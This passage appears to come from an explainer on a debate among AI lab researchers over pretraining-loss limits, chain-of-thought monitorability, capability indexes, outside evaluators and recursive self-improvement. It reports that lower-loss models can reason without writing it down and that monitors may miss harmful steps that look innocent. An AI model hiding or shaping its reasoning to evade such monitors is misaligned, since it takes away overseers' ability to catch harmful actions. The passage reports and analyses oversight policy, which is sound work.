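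Pachocki's proposal addresses a different danger, that a model with a stronger base may do more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI has found that its models can complete a wider range of tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan acknowledges all of this, but argues that better pretraining also produces stronger monitors, and that restricting only pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be the greater risk.

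*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss are consistently better at working without written reasoning. Changes in a model's architecture may increase this ability further. A stronger monitor only partly helps, because it cannot read reasoning that the model never wrote. It can still check the model's actions, but it may catch a harmful step too late if that step looks innocent.

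The best argument for a limit on loss is that loss may be a good guide to how much a model can do without leaving a readable record, even if it is a mediocre guide to the finished model's overall ability. A limit tied to the development of better monitors would then apply at about the point where the current ones fail. But developers can also measure that ability directly, by testing how long a task a model can complete without written reasoning. draganover wants all leading companies to publish how this length changes with loss, as OpenAI has done.

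### Several measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding other measures. Companies would track a general capability index after post-training and run internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. They would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain in it.

With invented limits of 0.88 for OpenAI's loss and 145 for the index, a rule that applied when a model crossed either limit would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 crossed only the loss limit, with a loss of 0.876 and a score of 137, while o3 crossed only the index limit, with a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. Either measure alone would therefore have missed one of them. The developer can't calculate an index score until most of the training is finished, so in practice loss would help it decide whether to go on to post-training, and the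 index would help it decide whether to use the resulting model.

Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the figures. They would have access similar to employees' and could test unreleased models, which are the most likely to speed up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting such evaluators. Kaplan also supports a waiting period, similar to Amodei's proposal, before a company uses a new frontier model for capabilities research.

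The two scientists agree on more than their exchange might suggest. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to keep using loss. Both published figures that their companies had kept secret, and both want to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, without human oversight. Anthropic is also slowing its pretraining for now. Amodei announced on 30 November that it would delay its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its model weights. The two scientists disagree about how much to rely on loss, and whether a limit on it would do harm if companies adopted it before the other measures were ready.

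Some critics would not base limits on the abilities of individual models. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that companies would keep discovering better methods while they waited below the limit. If someone stole those methods, the slowdown could end abruptly. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to exceed a limit, which Pachocki's milestones are supposed to provide. He would prefer caps on compute or a delay before companies deploy new models. Kaplan's plan to track the speed of AI research would reveal the accumulation of methods that worries Stein-Perlman, but would not stop it. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until companies had agreed on the rules.
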